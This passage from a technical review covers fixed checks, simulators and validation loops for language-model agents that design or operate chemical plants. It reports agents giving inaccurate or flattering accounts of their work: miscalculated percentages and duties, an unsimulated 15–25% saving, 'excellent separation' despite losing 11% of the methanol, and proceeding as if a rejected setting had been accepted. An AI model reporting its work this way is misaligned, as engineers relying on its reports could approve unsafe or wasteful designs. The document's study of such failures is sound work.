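Averaging is a better remedy because the mean of 60 independent readings has only about an eighth of the noise, which brings the strict tolerance down to 0.7 L/min. But averaging doesn't correct a meter that always reads high. Plants often use data reconciliation, which adjusts all the measurements slightly until the balances close. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) warns that a constant sensor error carries over into the adjusted values, and that statistical tests can find it only where the plant has more measurements than it needs.

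Measurement errors can also cancel within a balance. Tamhane and Mah analyze a unit with two streams entering, two leaving and three chemicals in each. The balances on the three chemicals were off by only 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26 standard deviations, all unremarkable. A different test calculates how much each meter reading must be adjusted for all three balances to close at once. Two readings needed adjustments of 2.73 and 2.62 standard deviations, above the threshold of 2.49. Their errors had nearly cancelled in each separate balance.

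Component balances track each chemical and must account for reactions. When one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen form two of ammonia, the number of molecules halves while the mass stays the same. A program that balanced moles without the reaction equation would reject a valid reactor design.

Combining checks can locate an error that one check only detects. In an ammonia process that Tamhane and Mah also examine, the balance test implicated two hydrogen readings equally, one in the feed and one in the gas leaving the ammonia separator. Discarding the separator reading led to negative hydrogen flows in five streams, while discarding the feed reading gave sensible flows everywhere and changed the hydrogen feed from 89 to 98 mol/s. Requiring flows to be positive therefore identified the feed reading as the likely error.

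### Reaction rates

A component balance does not limit how fast a reaction goes. Suppose an agent claims that the tank converts 90 percent of A at 350 K, and that each mole of A yields one mole of product. Of the 100 mol/min of A that enter, 10 leave unreacted and 90 leave as product, so the balance is satisfied. But at the claimed concentration of 0.1 mol/L, the rate law gives V·k·c = 100 × 1.00 × 0.1 = 10 mol/min, one ninth of the rate required for that conversion.

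For this kind of reaction in a well-mixed tank, the program can calculate the attainable conversion as k·V/(q + k·V), which is 50 percent at 350 K. The calculation requires the rate constant, the temperature and the time the liquid spends in the tank. For a reversible reaction, it also requires the equilibrium constant, because more time in the tank cannot raise the conversion past equilibrium.

The tolerance here depends more on the laboratory data than on the plant's sensors. Raising the 8750 in the exponent by 1 percent cuts k at 350 K by 22 percent and the conversion from 50 to 44 percent. An error of 1 K in the tank temperature changes k by about 7 percent.

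A rate law covers only the reactions someone has included in it. The plants at Louisville and in Florida exploded because of reactions their designers had not allowed for, and a check based on the intended reaction would have passed both.

### The energy balance at 360 K

Suppose the agent proposes running the tank at 360 K and leaves the coolant at 300 K. The rate constant doubles to 2.00 per minute and the concentration of A settles at 0.333 mol/L, so 66.7 mol/min react and release 3.335 MJ/min. The coolant removes 3.000 MJ/min, and warming the feed by 10 K takes up another 0.239 MJ/min. The remaining 96 kJ/min heats the tank's contents, which need 23.9 kJ to warm by 1 K, so the temperature starts to climb at 4.0 K/min.

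The surplus is about 3 percent of the heat released, so the program detects it only if the tolerance is smaller than that. When the program compares the proposal with the plant's model, the tolerance only has to cover rounding, perhaps 0.1 percent, so the proposal fails. The model would balance at 360 K only if the coolant were at 298.1 K.

The uncertainty about whether the model matches the plant is much larger. The program can estimate it by multiplying the standard deviation of each input by that input's effect on the balance. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 K for the coolant thermometer, 1 percent for the heat of reaction and 5 percent for UA, which contribute 25, 33 and 150 kJ/min. The square root of the sum of their squares is 156 kJ/min, so the surplus of 96 kJ/min is well within this uncertainty. UA contributes the most because nobody measures it directly and it falls as deposits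 build up on the cooling surface.

A proposal of 360 K with coolant at 298.1 K therefore passes the comparison with the model, but the real tank could still have an imbalance of about 300 kJ/min in either direction (1.96 × 156). That would initially change its temperature by almost 13 K/min. The engineer would learn more from re-estimating UA than from tightening the tolerance.

The steady balance also misses faster heating before the concentration settles. The 4 K/min figure assumes the concentration has already settled at 0.333 mol/L. If the tank reaches 360 K while the concentration is still 0.5 mol/L, the reaction releases 5.0 MJ/min, the surplus is 1.77 MJ/min and the temperature rises at 74 K/min. To catch this, the program has to use the current concentration in the balance instead of the final one.

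### Entropy

The second law requires a process to generate entropy or, at best, to leave the total unchanged. For a steady process, the balance in LibreTexts' *Entropy Accounting Equation* is:

0 = Σ Q/T(boundary) + Σ m·s(in) − Σ m·s(out) + S(generated)

Q is the heat flowing in at each boundary, T(boundary) is the absolute temperature there, m is a mass flow, and s is its entropy per kilogram. The program solves for S(generated) and rejects a negative value.

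WPI's *Entropy Rate Balance for Closed Systems* analyzes a claimed device that takes in 250 kW of heat at 500 K and 350 kW at 700 K, releases 500 kW at 1,000 K and delivers 100 kW of work. The energy balances, but the rate of entropy generation is −0.5 kW/K, so the device is impossible.

In the tank at 350 K, 2.5 MJ/min flows into coolant at 300 K, which generates entropy at 2,500 × (1/300 − 1/350), or about 1.2 kJ/(min·K). If an agent states the same cooling duty with coolant at 360 K, the result is −0.2 kJ/(min·K), which violates the second law even though the duty still balances the heat of reaction. This error can go undetected only when the agent supplies the duty as a number. A program that calculates the duty as UA·(T − T(coolant)) gets a negative value, because the coolant now heats the tank.

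Measurement noise makes the sign of the temperature difference doubtful when the two temperatures are close. If each thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.7 K. A cautious rule would be to accept the stated direction of heat flow only when the readings differ by at least 1.4 K.

Total entropy generation can also be positive when part of a unit violates the second law. Suppose hot gas cools from 180 to 80 °C in a heat exchanger and gives up 1,000 kW to water flowing the other way, which enters at 20 °C and leaves as steam at 100 °C. The gas is hotter than the water at both ends, and total entropy generation is positive, at about 0.23 kW/K. But most of the heat goes into boiling, and at the point where the water reaches 100 °C and starts to boil, the gas has already cooled to 93 °C. There, heat would have to flow from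 the colder gas to the hotter water, so the exchanger can't work. Only a check at points along the exchanger's length can detect this, so Schweidtmann's platform treats exchangers with crossed temperatures as a separate fault.

### Phase equilibrium

A liquid stays liquid only while its pressure is above its bubble pressure, at which the first vapor forms. For a mixture of similar substances, Raoult's law gives this pressure as:

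P(bubble) = Σ x·P(sat)

Here x is each substance's mole fraction in the liquid, and P(sat) is its vapor pressure when pure at that temperature. Mixtures of unlike substances need correction factors from experiments. The check compares P(bubble) with the actual pressure, so it requires the composition, temperature, pressure and property data.

Vapor pressure rises steeply with temperature. For water near 350 K, it rises about 4 percent per kelvin, so a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.5 K adds 2 percent uncertainty. The margin between the two pressures should cover at least twice that uncertainty, plus the error in the property data.

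The program can't run this test on the textbook tank, because the example specifies neither the liquid nor the pressure, so it should return "unknown" rather than a pass. Schweidtmann's platform follows this principle when it selects a method for calculating properties. If a fact such as the polarity of the mixture is missing, the platform recommends no method and requests the fact.

A simulation that uses the wrong property method predicts the wrong phases, even though its results are consistent with one another. For the gas mixture at 155 bar in the ammonia plant, the platform recommended two methods that the simulator could not run. The agents substituted a common one, Peng-Robinson, and the platform later reported that nobody had benchmarked it for most of the plant's mixtures. A calculation using Raoult's law would also have left out the carbon dioxide at Louisville, since it covers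 only the substances someone lists.

An error can be caught only if there is a check for it. One planted error was an ammonia product delivered above its boiling point, and none of the 466 rules flagged it.

### Equipment limits

Physical laws permit many states that a particular vessel can't withstand. Limit checks are simple inequalities: the pressure must stay below the design pressure, the cooling duty below what the cooling system can deliver, and the flow below what each pipe can carry. The limits come from equipment datasheets and, for older equipment, from inspections.

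Holding the tank at 360 K with colder coolant requires a cooling duty of 3.10 MJ/min. If the cooling system can deliver only 3.0 MJ/min (an assumed rating), the proposal fails even though it satisfies every balance. The check should also leave a margin for sensor noise. If the measured duty has a standard deviation of 50 kJ/min, the program must keep the measured value below about 2.92 MJ/min to be 95 percent confident that the true duty is within the rating. The margin is 1.64 standard deviations because only errors in one direction are dangerous.

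Missing comparisons seem to be a bigger problem than noise. Schweidtmann asked an agent to raise the ammonia plant's capacity from 1,500 to 1,800 tons a day. The agent changed 128 files, the mass balances closed and the rules reported no errors. But the agent had not resized any pipes, and no rule compared flow with pipe size. By the agent's own estimate, the flow in 36 pipes now exceeded the design velocity. In another trial, a relief valve was set to open above its vessel's design pressure, and the only result was a notice that a file had changed.

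A limit check also trusts the datasheet. It can't detect a corroded wall or a vent valve that no longer opens.

### Stability

At 350 K with coolant at 300 K, the tank satisfies every balance, but it will not stay in that state by itself.

As in a thermal runaway, stability depends on whether heat release or heat removal rises faster with temperature, so the program compares their slopes. Once the concentration has settled, the reaction releases heat at a rate of H·q·c(feed)·k/(1 + k), where the 1 is q/V. At 350 K this rate rises by 89 kJ/min per kelvin. Heat removal rises by UA + ρCp·q, which is 50 + 23.9, or 74 kJ/min per kelvin. Because heat release rises faster, a small temperature change in either direction grows.

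The stability check needs the heat capacity, which no balance at 350 K can test, and the value used here is suspicious. With water's value of 4.18 J/(g·K), the balance at 350 K would still close exactly, but heat removal would rise by 468 kJ/min per kelvin and the tank would be stable instead of unstable.

Comparing slopes is only half of the stability test, because it assumes that the concentration follows the temperature at once. To include the delay, an engineer linearizes the balances, replacing them with straight-line approximations near the operating point. The University of Michigan's *Linearized Stability of a CSTR* begins such an analysis from the same two balances. For a small deviation x in concentration and y in temperature at 350 K, the result is:

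dx/dt = −2.00·x − 0.0357·y

dy/dt = 209·x + 4.38·y

Deviations then grow or shrink as exp(λt), where λ² − 2.38·λ − 1.29 = 0. The solutions are 2.83 and −0.45 per minute. The positive one means a deviation doubles about every 15 seconds.

With coolant at 300 K, the equations have two other steady solutions, at 324.5 and 369.7 K. LearnChemE's *multiple steady states in a non isothermal cstr summary* gives the general rule that the middle of three steady states is unstable. It adds that some tanks never settle at a steady state but oscillate around it.

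| Tank temperature (K) | Share of A converted (%) | Heat surplus (kJ/min) | Rise in heat made, per K (kJ/min) | Rise in heat removed, per K (kJ/min) | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324.5 | 12 | 0 | 45 | 74 | Die out |
| 350 | 50 | 0 | 89 | 74 | Grow steadily |
| 360 | 67 | 96 | 75 | 74 | Not a steady state |
| 369.7 | 79 | 0 | 53 | 74 | Grow as oscillations |

The steady state at 369.7 K is unstable, even though cooling rises faster with temperature than heating does. The solutions of λ² − 2.72·λ + 4.21 = 0 have a positive real part, so the temperature swings up and down about every four minutes, by more each time. A program that compared only the slopes of heating and cooling would wrongly classify it as stable.

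Automatic control can make the 350 K point usable. Suppose a controller lowers the coolant temperature by K degrees for every degree the tank warms, and the coolant responds instantly. The slope condition is met once K exceeds 0.31, but deviations die out only when K exceeds 1.14. A real cooling system responds with a delay, so the check should use the plant's actual controller settings and delays.

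The stability check depends on two estimated slopes. Near 350 K they differ by 17 percent, so moderate errors in the reaction data or UA could change the result. The program should repeat the calculation over the plausible range of each input and accept a point only if it is stable throughout. Even then, the check covers only small disturbances and does not show that the tank would recover from a pump failure.

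### What a pass proves

A proposal must satisfy the balances, the entropy test and phase equilibrium. If the data are right, a proposal that violates any of these by more than the tolerance describes a state that can't exist. For this tank, satisfying the component balance, the rate law and the energy balance is also enough to show that the model has a steady state at the proposed values. Passing the full stability calculation shows that this state is stable under small disturbances, and passing the limit checks shows that the equipment can tolerate that state. These results apply to the real tank only if the model describes it well.

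The program's success does not carry over to faults that no rule covers. It found all 19 errors that Schweidtmann wrote while knowing the rules, but only four of the 12 written by a separate agent that could not see them. Those four were a mistyped valve label, one vessel placed on top of another, an altered risk rating and a shutdown system that shared a sensor with the controller it was meant to back up. None involved a balance or a phase. Twelve faults are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the contrast with 19 out of 19 is a good reason to have someone who has not seen the rules write the test errors.

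A failed rule can also prevent later rules from being checked. Schweidtmann's program stops at the first group of rules that fails, so after a 20 percent capacity increase its first pass reached only 5 of the 161 files that the change was expected to affect. *Vibe Building* recommends reporting the margin for each constraint separately, so that the agent can see what to repair. For the 360 K proposal, reporting "96 kJ/min too much heat" is more useful than reporting only that it was rejected.

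Someone also has to check the program that does the checking. In the ammonia project, agents wrote some of the calculation scripts, and Tacke and colleagues found that such code can implement a correct rule incorrectly.

Even if the code has no errors, an action can pass every check and still be unwise. The tank at 324.5 K satisfies every balance and is stable, but it leaves 88 percent of A unreacted. At 350 K it fails the stability test but converts four times as much, so with a good controller that may be the better temperature to run at. The choice depends on what the product is worth, whether the downstream equipment can separate the leftover A, how far the operators trust the controller and what happens if the cooling stops, none of which appears in the tank's equations.

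## Giving the model engineering knowledge and a process simulator

Checks that reject bad proposals do little to help the model make better ones, so engineers also put documents into its prompt, train it further on engineering data, or connect it to a process simulator. Only the simulator solves the equations of a process, so it alone provides any guarantee about the numbers, and that guarantee is narrower than it first appears.

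### Documents and knowledge graphs

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt. Typically, software cuts the documents into short passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A knowledge graph stores individual facts and the links between them, such as which pump feeds which reactor, so a query can return the exact fact instead of a passage with similar wording.

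In both cases an engineer can trace which facts the model received, but the model still writes the answer. The pharmaceutical chatbot in the Delft review used a knowledge graph, but its hallucinations spread despite retrieval. This can happen when, for example, a model first looks up the wrong solvent, and every later query returns a true fact about a solvent that the plant does not use.

The search can also miss information the model needs. In *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach*, Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025) tried to retrieve the operating limits of a benzene process from documents. The system did not produce limits for every variable, possibly because of the documents' formatting or the search method, so they relied on the model's own knowledge instead.

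Documents help more when the task is to follow a manual. The chemical company BASF has an in-house simulator, Chemasim, whose input language uses German keywords and barely appears in public text. In *Context is all you need*, Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026) put Chemasim's technical documentation and some annotated examples into the prompt, with no extra training. Claude models from version 4.5 and GPT models from version 5.2 mostly wrote valid input on the first attempt. Older models made serious syntax errors or wrote in a made-up language.

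Mistakes in that task are easy to find because Chemasim does not run invalid input. However, it would run without an error if a pressure limit had been copied from an outdated datasheet.

### Further training

Developers can also train an existing model further on engineering text. *A large language model system for the field of chemical engineering technology* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemELLM, a Chinese model for chemical engineering. Its developers started with Spark-70B, a general model, and trained it on 19 billion tokens of chemical-engineering text and then on 2.75 million example questions and answers. They report that ChemELLM beat mainstream general models on key tasks in ChemEBench, a benchmark that the same project created.

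This training makes correct engineering statements more probable without adding a rule to enforce them. In a sample answer, ChemELLM gives the reaction that removes nitric oxide from exhaust gas as 4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O. The equation is balanced because the model learned a correct one, not because any part of the system counted the atoms.

Training has a clearer benefit when the output must follow a strict format. *CRAFTS* describes seven agents that build simulations from a written request and a process diagram. Three of them run on small Qwen models (7 or 8 billion parameters) that the researchers trained to read the diagram, list the equipment and connections, and choose the specifications. The full system completed 75 of 82 test requests (91.5 percent), compared with 36.6 percent without the extra training.

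Even after training, the system completed none of the requests when the researchers removed the engineering notes from its prompts. This result may exaggerate the value of the notes, since the models had been trained with such notes in their prompts. Although the researchers kept all variants of a process together in either the training set or the test set, both sets came from the same collection of requests, so a plant with unfamiliar equipment would be a harder test.

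### What happens in a simulator call

Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.0 to AVEVA Process Simulation, a commercial simulator. The model could call 16 functions, such as adding a piece of equipment or reading a variable. In one trial, the user asked for a simulation that separates water from methanol, and the work went as follows:

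1. The request specified 10 kg/s of feed, half water and half methanol by moles, at 80 °C and 1 bar.
2. The agent chose a property method, the set of formulas for predicting how the mixture boils. It picked NRTL, which uses parameters fitted to experiments to describe how unlike molecules interact.
3. It built the flowsheet by adding a feed, a distillation column and two product outlets. The user drew the connections, because the simulator's programming interface did not reveal the names of the column's ports.
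4. It set the specifications, including 15 stages, feed entering at stage 8, and a reflux ratio of 2. This ratio compares the condensed liquid returned to the top of the column with the liquid taken off as product.
5. The user switched the column from an approximate to a rigorous calculation, a step that often fails to converge. This time the solver found a solution.
6. The agent read the results and wrote a summary.

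The job took 23 function calls. When the user instead dictated each step, the agent made no wrong calls, but the user had to know every setting in advance. Liang and colleagues think an experienced engineer would probably have built it faster by hand.

In another trial the agent revised its own settings. The user wanted methanol of at least 95 mol% from an existing column that gave 84.2. The agent raised the reflux ratio from 1.0 to 1.5 and got 96.3. To save energy, it then tried 1.2 and 1.4, which gave 91.5 and 93.9, and settled on 1.45, which gave 95.1. The heating duty rose by 6 percent.

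If a run fails, the agent receives the error message. Chemasim often gives the location of a syntax error, so the agent can correct the line and run again. Failures to converge are harder to diagnose, and Schäfer and colleagues instruct their agent to avoid them by making one change at a time. The agent may store a result as the starting guess for the next run only if the run succeeded.

For a new column, the agent starts with specifications that the solver handles easily. One Chemasim example has a feed of 50,000 kg/h containing 18 percent water. The input first fixes the reflux ratio and a bottom flow of 9,000 kg/h, which equals the flow of water in the feed. Once the column converges, the user or agent replaces both specifications with the purity of each product. A column like this has two degrees of freedom, so each new specification has to replace an existing one.

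The simulator's guarantee covers only the values it returns for the chosen flowsheet, property method and specifications, not what the model writes about them. Liang and colleagues found that their agent copied simulator values correctly every time but made mistakes in its own arithmetic. It reported the rise from 84.2 to 95.1 mol% as 10.9 percent, when it is 10.9 percentage points, or 12.9 percent. It also gave the column's total heating and cooling as 20.6 MJ per hour, but the simulator's two duties add up to 20.6 MJ per second, which is 3,600 times as much.

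Liang and colleagues graded 11 of the agent's suggestions for improving the column and rated three very good, four sound but incomplete, three irrelevant and one potentially misleading. The agent predicted that using the hot bottom product to warm the feed would cut energy use by 15 to 25 percent, but it had not simulated the change. The researchers considered a saving of 2 to 5 percent of the reboiler's heat more realistic.

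The agent said the column it had built had "excellent separation performance". The top product was 99.5 mol% methanol, but the water leaving the bottom was only 89.7 mol% pure. That stream carried about 0.73 kg/s of methanol, 11 percent of what had entered. Software could prevent the arithmetic errors by calculating every derived figure, but someone still has to decide whether losing 11 percent of the methanol is acceptable.

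### Building flowsheets from descriptions

Two of the four main studies of flowsheet building report success rates on a large set of requests, and the other two describe individual cases.

| Study | Language model and simulator | Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0, AVEVA | One water–methanol column | Worked, with a person doing some steps | None |
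| Schäfer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Chemasim | Six design problems | Workable designs for four, trouble with two | None |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4o, the researchers' own simulator | 1,000 written descriptions | 80.3% converged | Best other agent system 49.2%; GPT-4o alone 23.4%; people 100% |
| *CRAFTS* | Qwen models, IDAES (open source) | 82 requests with diagrams | 91.5% passed every stage | Best alternative system 79.3% |

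The two percentages are not comparable, because the tasks and simulators differ. The *CRAFTS* researchers rebuilt a version of Tian's design with GPT-5 mini, and it completed 68.3 percent of their own requests.

Tian and colleagues attribute much of their gain to running the simulator repeatedly. In a typical failure, GPT-4o alone gave a flash drum, a vessel that splits a stream into vapor and liquid, only one outlet. The agent system proposes several designs, runs them, and returns to failed ones that look promising. It used about a million tokens and 15 minutes per design. Three doctoral students took an average of 2 hours 18 minutes, but all of their simulations converged.

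The same study gives another reason not to let a language model judge designs. An evaluation agent scored each design out of 100 for cost, environmental impact, safety, technical feasibility and layout. It gave GPT-4o's unaided designs average scores between 70 and 77, although more than three quarters of those designs never produced a converged simulation.

In *CRAFTS*, each agent writes a file in a set format, such as a list of equipment and connections or a list of specifications, and a fixed program checks the file before the next agent may use it. If a file fails its check, the system sends it back to the stage responsible instead of starting over. Another fixed program, not a language model, turns the accepted files into the simulation. For one process that makes benzene, the files contained seven pieces of equipment, seven connections and 16 specifications, which left no degrees of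 freedom.

Of the 82 requests, 75 needed at least one such repair, and without the repair step only 18.3 percent succeeded. Combining the connections and specifications in a single step cut the success rate to 30.5 percent.

A flowsheet can pass every stage without being what the user wanted, because it can converge even with a stream in the wrong place. The researchers separately compared each flowsheet with a reference version, and the average score for connections was 0.782, where 1 is a perfect match. Even if all seven failed requests had scored zero, the 75 successful ones would average only about 0.86. Some of the differences may be legitimate alternatives.

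The BASF study tested design decisions more directly. Schäfer and colleagues replaced the names of the chemicals with letters so the agent could not recall a published process. The agent had tools that calculated boiling points, the compositions at which liquids separate into layers, and azeotropes. An azeotrope is a mixture whose vapor has the same composition as its liquid, so boiling does not separate it.

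The first problem was to make ethylbenzene without any column exceeding 120 °C at the bottom. The heaviest by-product boils at 183 °C at atmospheric pressure, but the agent calculated that it boils at 113 °C at 0.12 bar, so it ran the by-product's column under vacuum. To separate acetone from chloroform, the agent used two columns at different pressures, because the azeotrope's composition shifts with pressure. It estimated that the stream recycled between them would be about twice the feed. In the rigorous simulation, it was more than three times the feed, and the second column had 120 stages and a reflux ratio of 40. Other researchers usually prefer to separate this mixture by adding a solvent, an option the agent did not have.

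A first design that converges may be far from the best one. To separate water from dioxane, the agent proposed a single column with benzene as an entrainer, an added substance that changes how the mixture boils. It added a second column only after the researchers asked for lower operating costs. They expect this change to cut energy use by more than 60 percent. The agent also could not consider that benzene causes cancer, because the chemicals' names were hidden from it and the equations of a flowsheet do not include toxicity.

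The agent had trouble with the two hardest mixtures. For n-propanol, benzene and toluene, a workable plan adds extra benzene to get past a boundary that ordinary distillation cannot cross. The agent added toluene instead and planned a split that the boundary makes impossible, even after a hint. The second agent, which ran the simulations, could not deal with the resulting failure. A solver may fail to converge because its starting guess is poor or because the task is impossible, and the cause may not be clear from the error message.

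### Tuning a benzene process

Zeng and colleagues gave their agents a finished flowsheet and asked them to find better settings. The process, hydrodealkylation, turns toluene and hydrogen into benzene and methane. Agents running on o3 could change the temperature of the heater before the reactor, the temperatures of two flash drums, and the pressure drop at the second drum. One agent first proposed a range for each setting. Others then suggested values, tested them in the IDAES simulator, and revised them.

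The researchers compared the agents with IPOPT, a standard optimizer that follows the slopes of the equations, and with a grid search that tried 10,000 combinations. All three methods used the ranges the agent had proposed.

| Goal | Agents | IPOPT | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest operating cost ($ per year) | 579,200 | 566,000 | 566,000 |
| Highest benzene yield (million mol per year) | 16.44 | 15.65 | 17.50 |
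| Highest yield per dollar (mol) | 17.23 | 17.62 | 17.62 |
| Iterations | 21–43 | 35–81 | 10,000 |

The agents came within about 2 percent of the best result for cost and for yield per dollar, and within 6 percent for yield. They finished in 10 to 20 minutes, while the grid search took 10.5 hours. Zeng and colleagues do not report a running time for IPOPT, which is the more relevant comparison because an iteration of a numerical optimizer usually takes far less time than a conversation between agents.

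The ranges affected the outcome more than the choice of method. Both conventional methods found the lowest cost with the heater at 827.2 K, the bottom of its range. That limit was the average of five guesses by the language model, ranging from 773 to 873 K. The simulation also assumed that 75 percent of the toluene reacts at any temperature, so a colder reactor saved fuel without reducing output. In a real reactor, cooling would slow the reaction. With an activation energy of 200 kilojoules per mole (an illustrative figure), the reaction would be about ten times slower at 827 K than at 900 K.

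The agent's explanations were plausible but sometimes wrong. In a separate run, it argued that warmer flash drums would reduce the cost of refrigeration. But the study's cost formula includes heating for the second drum, at about nine times the price of cooling per unit of energy, and both conventional methods found the lowest cost with both drums at their coldest limits. Another agent wrote that the gas leaves the reactor slightly cooler than it enters "because the reaction is exothermic". An exothermic reaction releases heat, which makes the gas in an insulated reactor hotter. The simulator could not correct this error because nobody had turned the claim into an input.

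A bigger problem is that the reported benzene yields are higher than the feed allows. The plant receives 0.30 mol of toluene per second, or 9.46 million mol a year, and each molecule of toluene can make only one of benzene. The reported yields for all three methods were at least 15.65 million mol. The formula uses the flow of benzene at the reactor, so it can count the same benzene again each time the recycle brings it back.

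All three methods maximized this number by heating the first drum to about 369.6 K, the top of its range. A hotter drum sends more benzene into the vapor, of which 80 percent returns to the reactor and 20 percent leaves as waste gas. Maximizing this "yield" could therefore reduce the amount of benzene the plant sells without violating the mass balances.

### Ethanol and water

Liang and colleagues describe the simulator as an automatic check for novices because it enforces the laws of physics. It enforces the mass and energy balances, but it calculates how a mixture behaves using the property method that the user or agent selects.

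Suppose an agent has to recover ethanol from 100 kmol/h of a mixture that is 40 mol% ethanol and 60 mol% water. It specifies a top product of 99 mol% ethanol and a bottom product of 1 mol%. The balances on the total flow and on ethanol then determine both flows:

D + B = 100

0.99·D + 0.01·B = 40

The solution is D = 39.8 kmol/h at the top and B = 60.2 kmol/h at the bottom. The ethanol adds up to 40 kmol/h and the water to 60 kmol/h.

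If the agent chooses the ideal-mixture method, the simulator uses Raoult's law. Near 78 °C, pure ethanol has a vapor pressure of about 100 kPa and pure water about 44 kPa. The ratio, called the relative volatility α, is 2.3, so under Raoult's law the vapor is always richer in ethanol than the liquid. The Fenske equation gives the smallest number of stages that could achieve the separation:

N = ln[(0.99/0.01)·(0.99/0.01)] / ln α = 9.19/0.83 ≈ 11

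The simulated column delivers the specified products with 22 stages and a reflux ratio of about 2.4. Neither figure is unusual, the heat balance closes, and the simulator reports success.

Real ethanol and water do not mix ideally. A better method multiplies each term in Raoult's law by an activity coefficient γ, a correction factor fitted to experiments:

y·P = x·γ·P(sat)

Here y is a substance's mole fraction in the vapor, x its mole fraction in the liquid and P the total pressure. In liquid that is mostly ethanol, water escapes much more readily than Raoult's law predicts. At about 89 mol% ethanol and atmospheric pressure, γ is close to 1 for ethanol and about 2.3 for water. This offsets ethanol's higher vapor pressure, so the vapor and the liquid have the same composition. The mixture is an azeotrope, and adding stages cannot concentrate the top product beyond that composition.

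If someone builds the column and draws off 39.8 kmol/h at the top, that stream contains at most 35.4 kmol/h of ethanol. The other 4.6 kmol/h, over 11 percent of the ethanol in the feed, leaves with the water. The top product is about 11 mol% water instead of 1 mol%, and a taller column would not help.

A balance check cannot find this error, because the false design satisfies the balances. Repeating the simulation with a method such as NRTL would reveal it, provided the simulator has fitted parameters for ethanol and water. Using a tool like BASF's to find the azeotropes before designing anything would also reveal it. But if that tool also uses the ideal method, it will find none and its result will agree with the faulty simulation, so the calculation has to be compared with measured data for the mixture.

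### Four faults behind a converged result

A simulation can solve even when the agent's specification is wrong. In the water–methanol trial, the agent tried to set the top product to 5 kg/s, although the feed contained 6.4 kg/s of methanol, so at least 1.4 kg/s of methanol would have left with the water. The simulator calculates the top product flow from other settings and did not accept the value, but the agent continued as if it had, and the simulation still showed as solved. The final flow was 5.68 kg/s. Software can catch this by reading back every setting after the agent writes it and by comparing the results with the original request rather than the agent's own specifications.

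False convergence means the solver stops before it reaches the solution. Recycle loops are a common cause. Suppose 1 kg/h of an impurity enters a loop, and a purge removes 1 percent of the circulating amount on each pass. At steady state the purge must remove 1 kg/h, so 100 kg/h must circulate. A simple solver starts at zero and recalculates the flow pass by pass. If it stops once the flow changes by less than 0.1 percent per pass, it stops at about 91 kg/h, when the purge is removing only 0.91 kg/h.

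If the recycle has not settled, the impurity balance over the whole plant can be 9 percent off even when the total flow looks right. The answer can also change when someone tightens the tolerance or starts from a different guess. Some runs in the benzene study may have ended before the recycle settled. IPOPT and the grid search both set the first drum to 369.6 K in their highest-yield results. Because the conversion is fixed and the second drum is outside the recycle, the benzene flow at the reactor should be the same in both, but the reported values differ by 12 percent.

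A different starting guess can also lead to a different valid solution. With coolant at 300 K, the textbook reactor has three steady states, and a steady-state simulator may return any of them without indicating which are stable.

Property formulas can also fail outside the range of the data behind them. A common version of the Antoine equation, with constants fitted for water between 1 and 100 °C, is:

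log₁₀ P = 8.07131 − 1730.63/(T + 233.426)

P is the vapor pressure in millimeters of mercury and T is the temperature in °C. At 200 °C the formula gives 16.0 bar, close to the true 15.5. At 400 °C it gives 291 bar without producing an error, although water is supercritical above 374 °C and has no vapor pressure there. A program should therefore store the temperature, pressure and composition ranges published with the constants and check every stream against them. It is also a warning sign if two property methods agree in normal operation but diverge at the proposed conditions.

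The last fault is a mismatch between the simulation and the plant. The water–methanol simulation assumed that each tray in the column separates as well as theory allows. If real trays were 70 percent as effective, a column that needs 13 ideal stages would need about 19 trays. The agent noticed the assumption but did not question it. It recommended better trays, which could not have improved the results because the simulation already assumed perfect ones.

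Engineers can detect this fault only by comparing the simulation's predictions with measurements, which will differ from them in the same direction day after day. For example, the methanol may always be less pure than predicted at the same reflux ratio. Sensor noise would scatter the differences in both directions. Engineers can then adjust the tray efficiency until the model fits, as they do when they update a digital twin to match a running plant. But a biased analyzer would produce the same pattern, and adjusting the efficiency would then hide the real cause. A plant that has not been built has no measurements, so its designers have to use data from a pilot plant or a similar column and repeat the simulation over the plausible range of efficiencies.

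## Placing fixed checks between the agent and the running plant

Designers can compare a simulation with measured data before anyone builds the plant. On a running plant, a wrong setpoint takes effect within seconds, so the checks have to run automatically, between the agent and the controllers. There are four main designs: software can simulate the agent's proposal first, check it against the plant's drawings, restrict the agent to setpoints that an ordinary controller carries out, or correct the proposal just enough to keep the plant within its limits.

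One example shows how the designs differ. Suppose the cooled tank from the earlier example is at 360 K, the concentration of A has settled at 0.333 mol/L, and the tank must stay below 365 K. An agent proposes a coolant setpoint of 300 K. At that setpoint, the tank would start to warm at 4.0 K/min, and solving the two balances forward in time shows that it would pass 365 K in less than half a minute.

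### Simulating the proposal first

Vyas and Mercangöz, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, describe a loop of proposal, simulation, validation and reprompting. For the tank, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a coolant setpoint of 300 K.
2. A digital twin starts from the plant's present state and simulates the proposal.
3. The validator compares the result with the limits and rejects the proposal, because the simulated tank passes 365 K.
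4. The reprompter returns the reason to the agent and asks for another proposal.
5. The loop ends when a proposal passes or the agent has used up its attempts.

If the agent now proposes 295 K, the simulated tank stays below 365 K but cools to about 318 K, where only 7 percent of A reacts. A validator that checks only the temperature limit would accept this proposal, and the plant would lose most of its production. The acceptance criteria therefore have to include production as well as temperature.

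Vyas and Mercangöz tried the loop on a small Arduino heater kit, where the agent had to switch the heaters off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. Reprompting raised the share of correct actions from 60 to 85 percent for GPT-3.5, and from 99.6 to 99.8 percent for GPT-4o. The task was so simple that they left out the digital twin and put the control logic into the validator, which was itself a language-model agent. The experiment therefore provides evidence for reprompting but did not test simulation.

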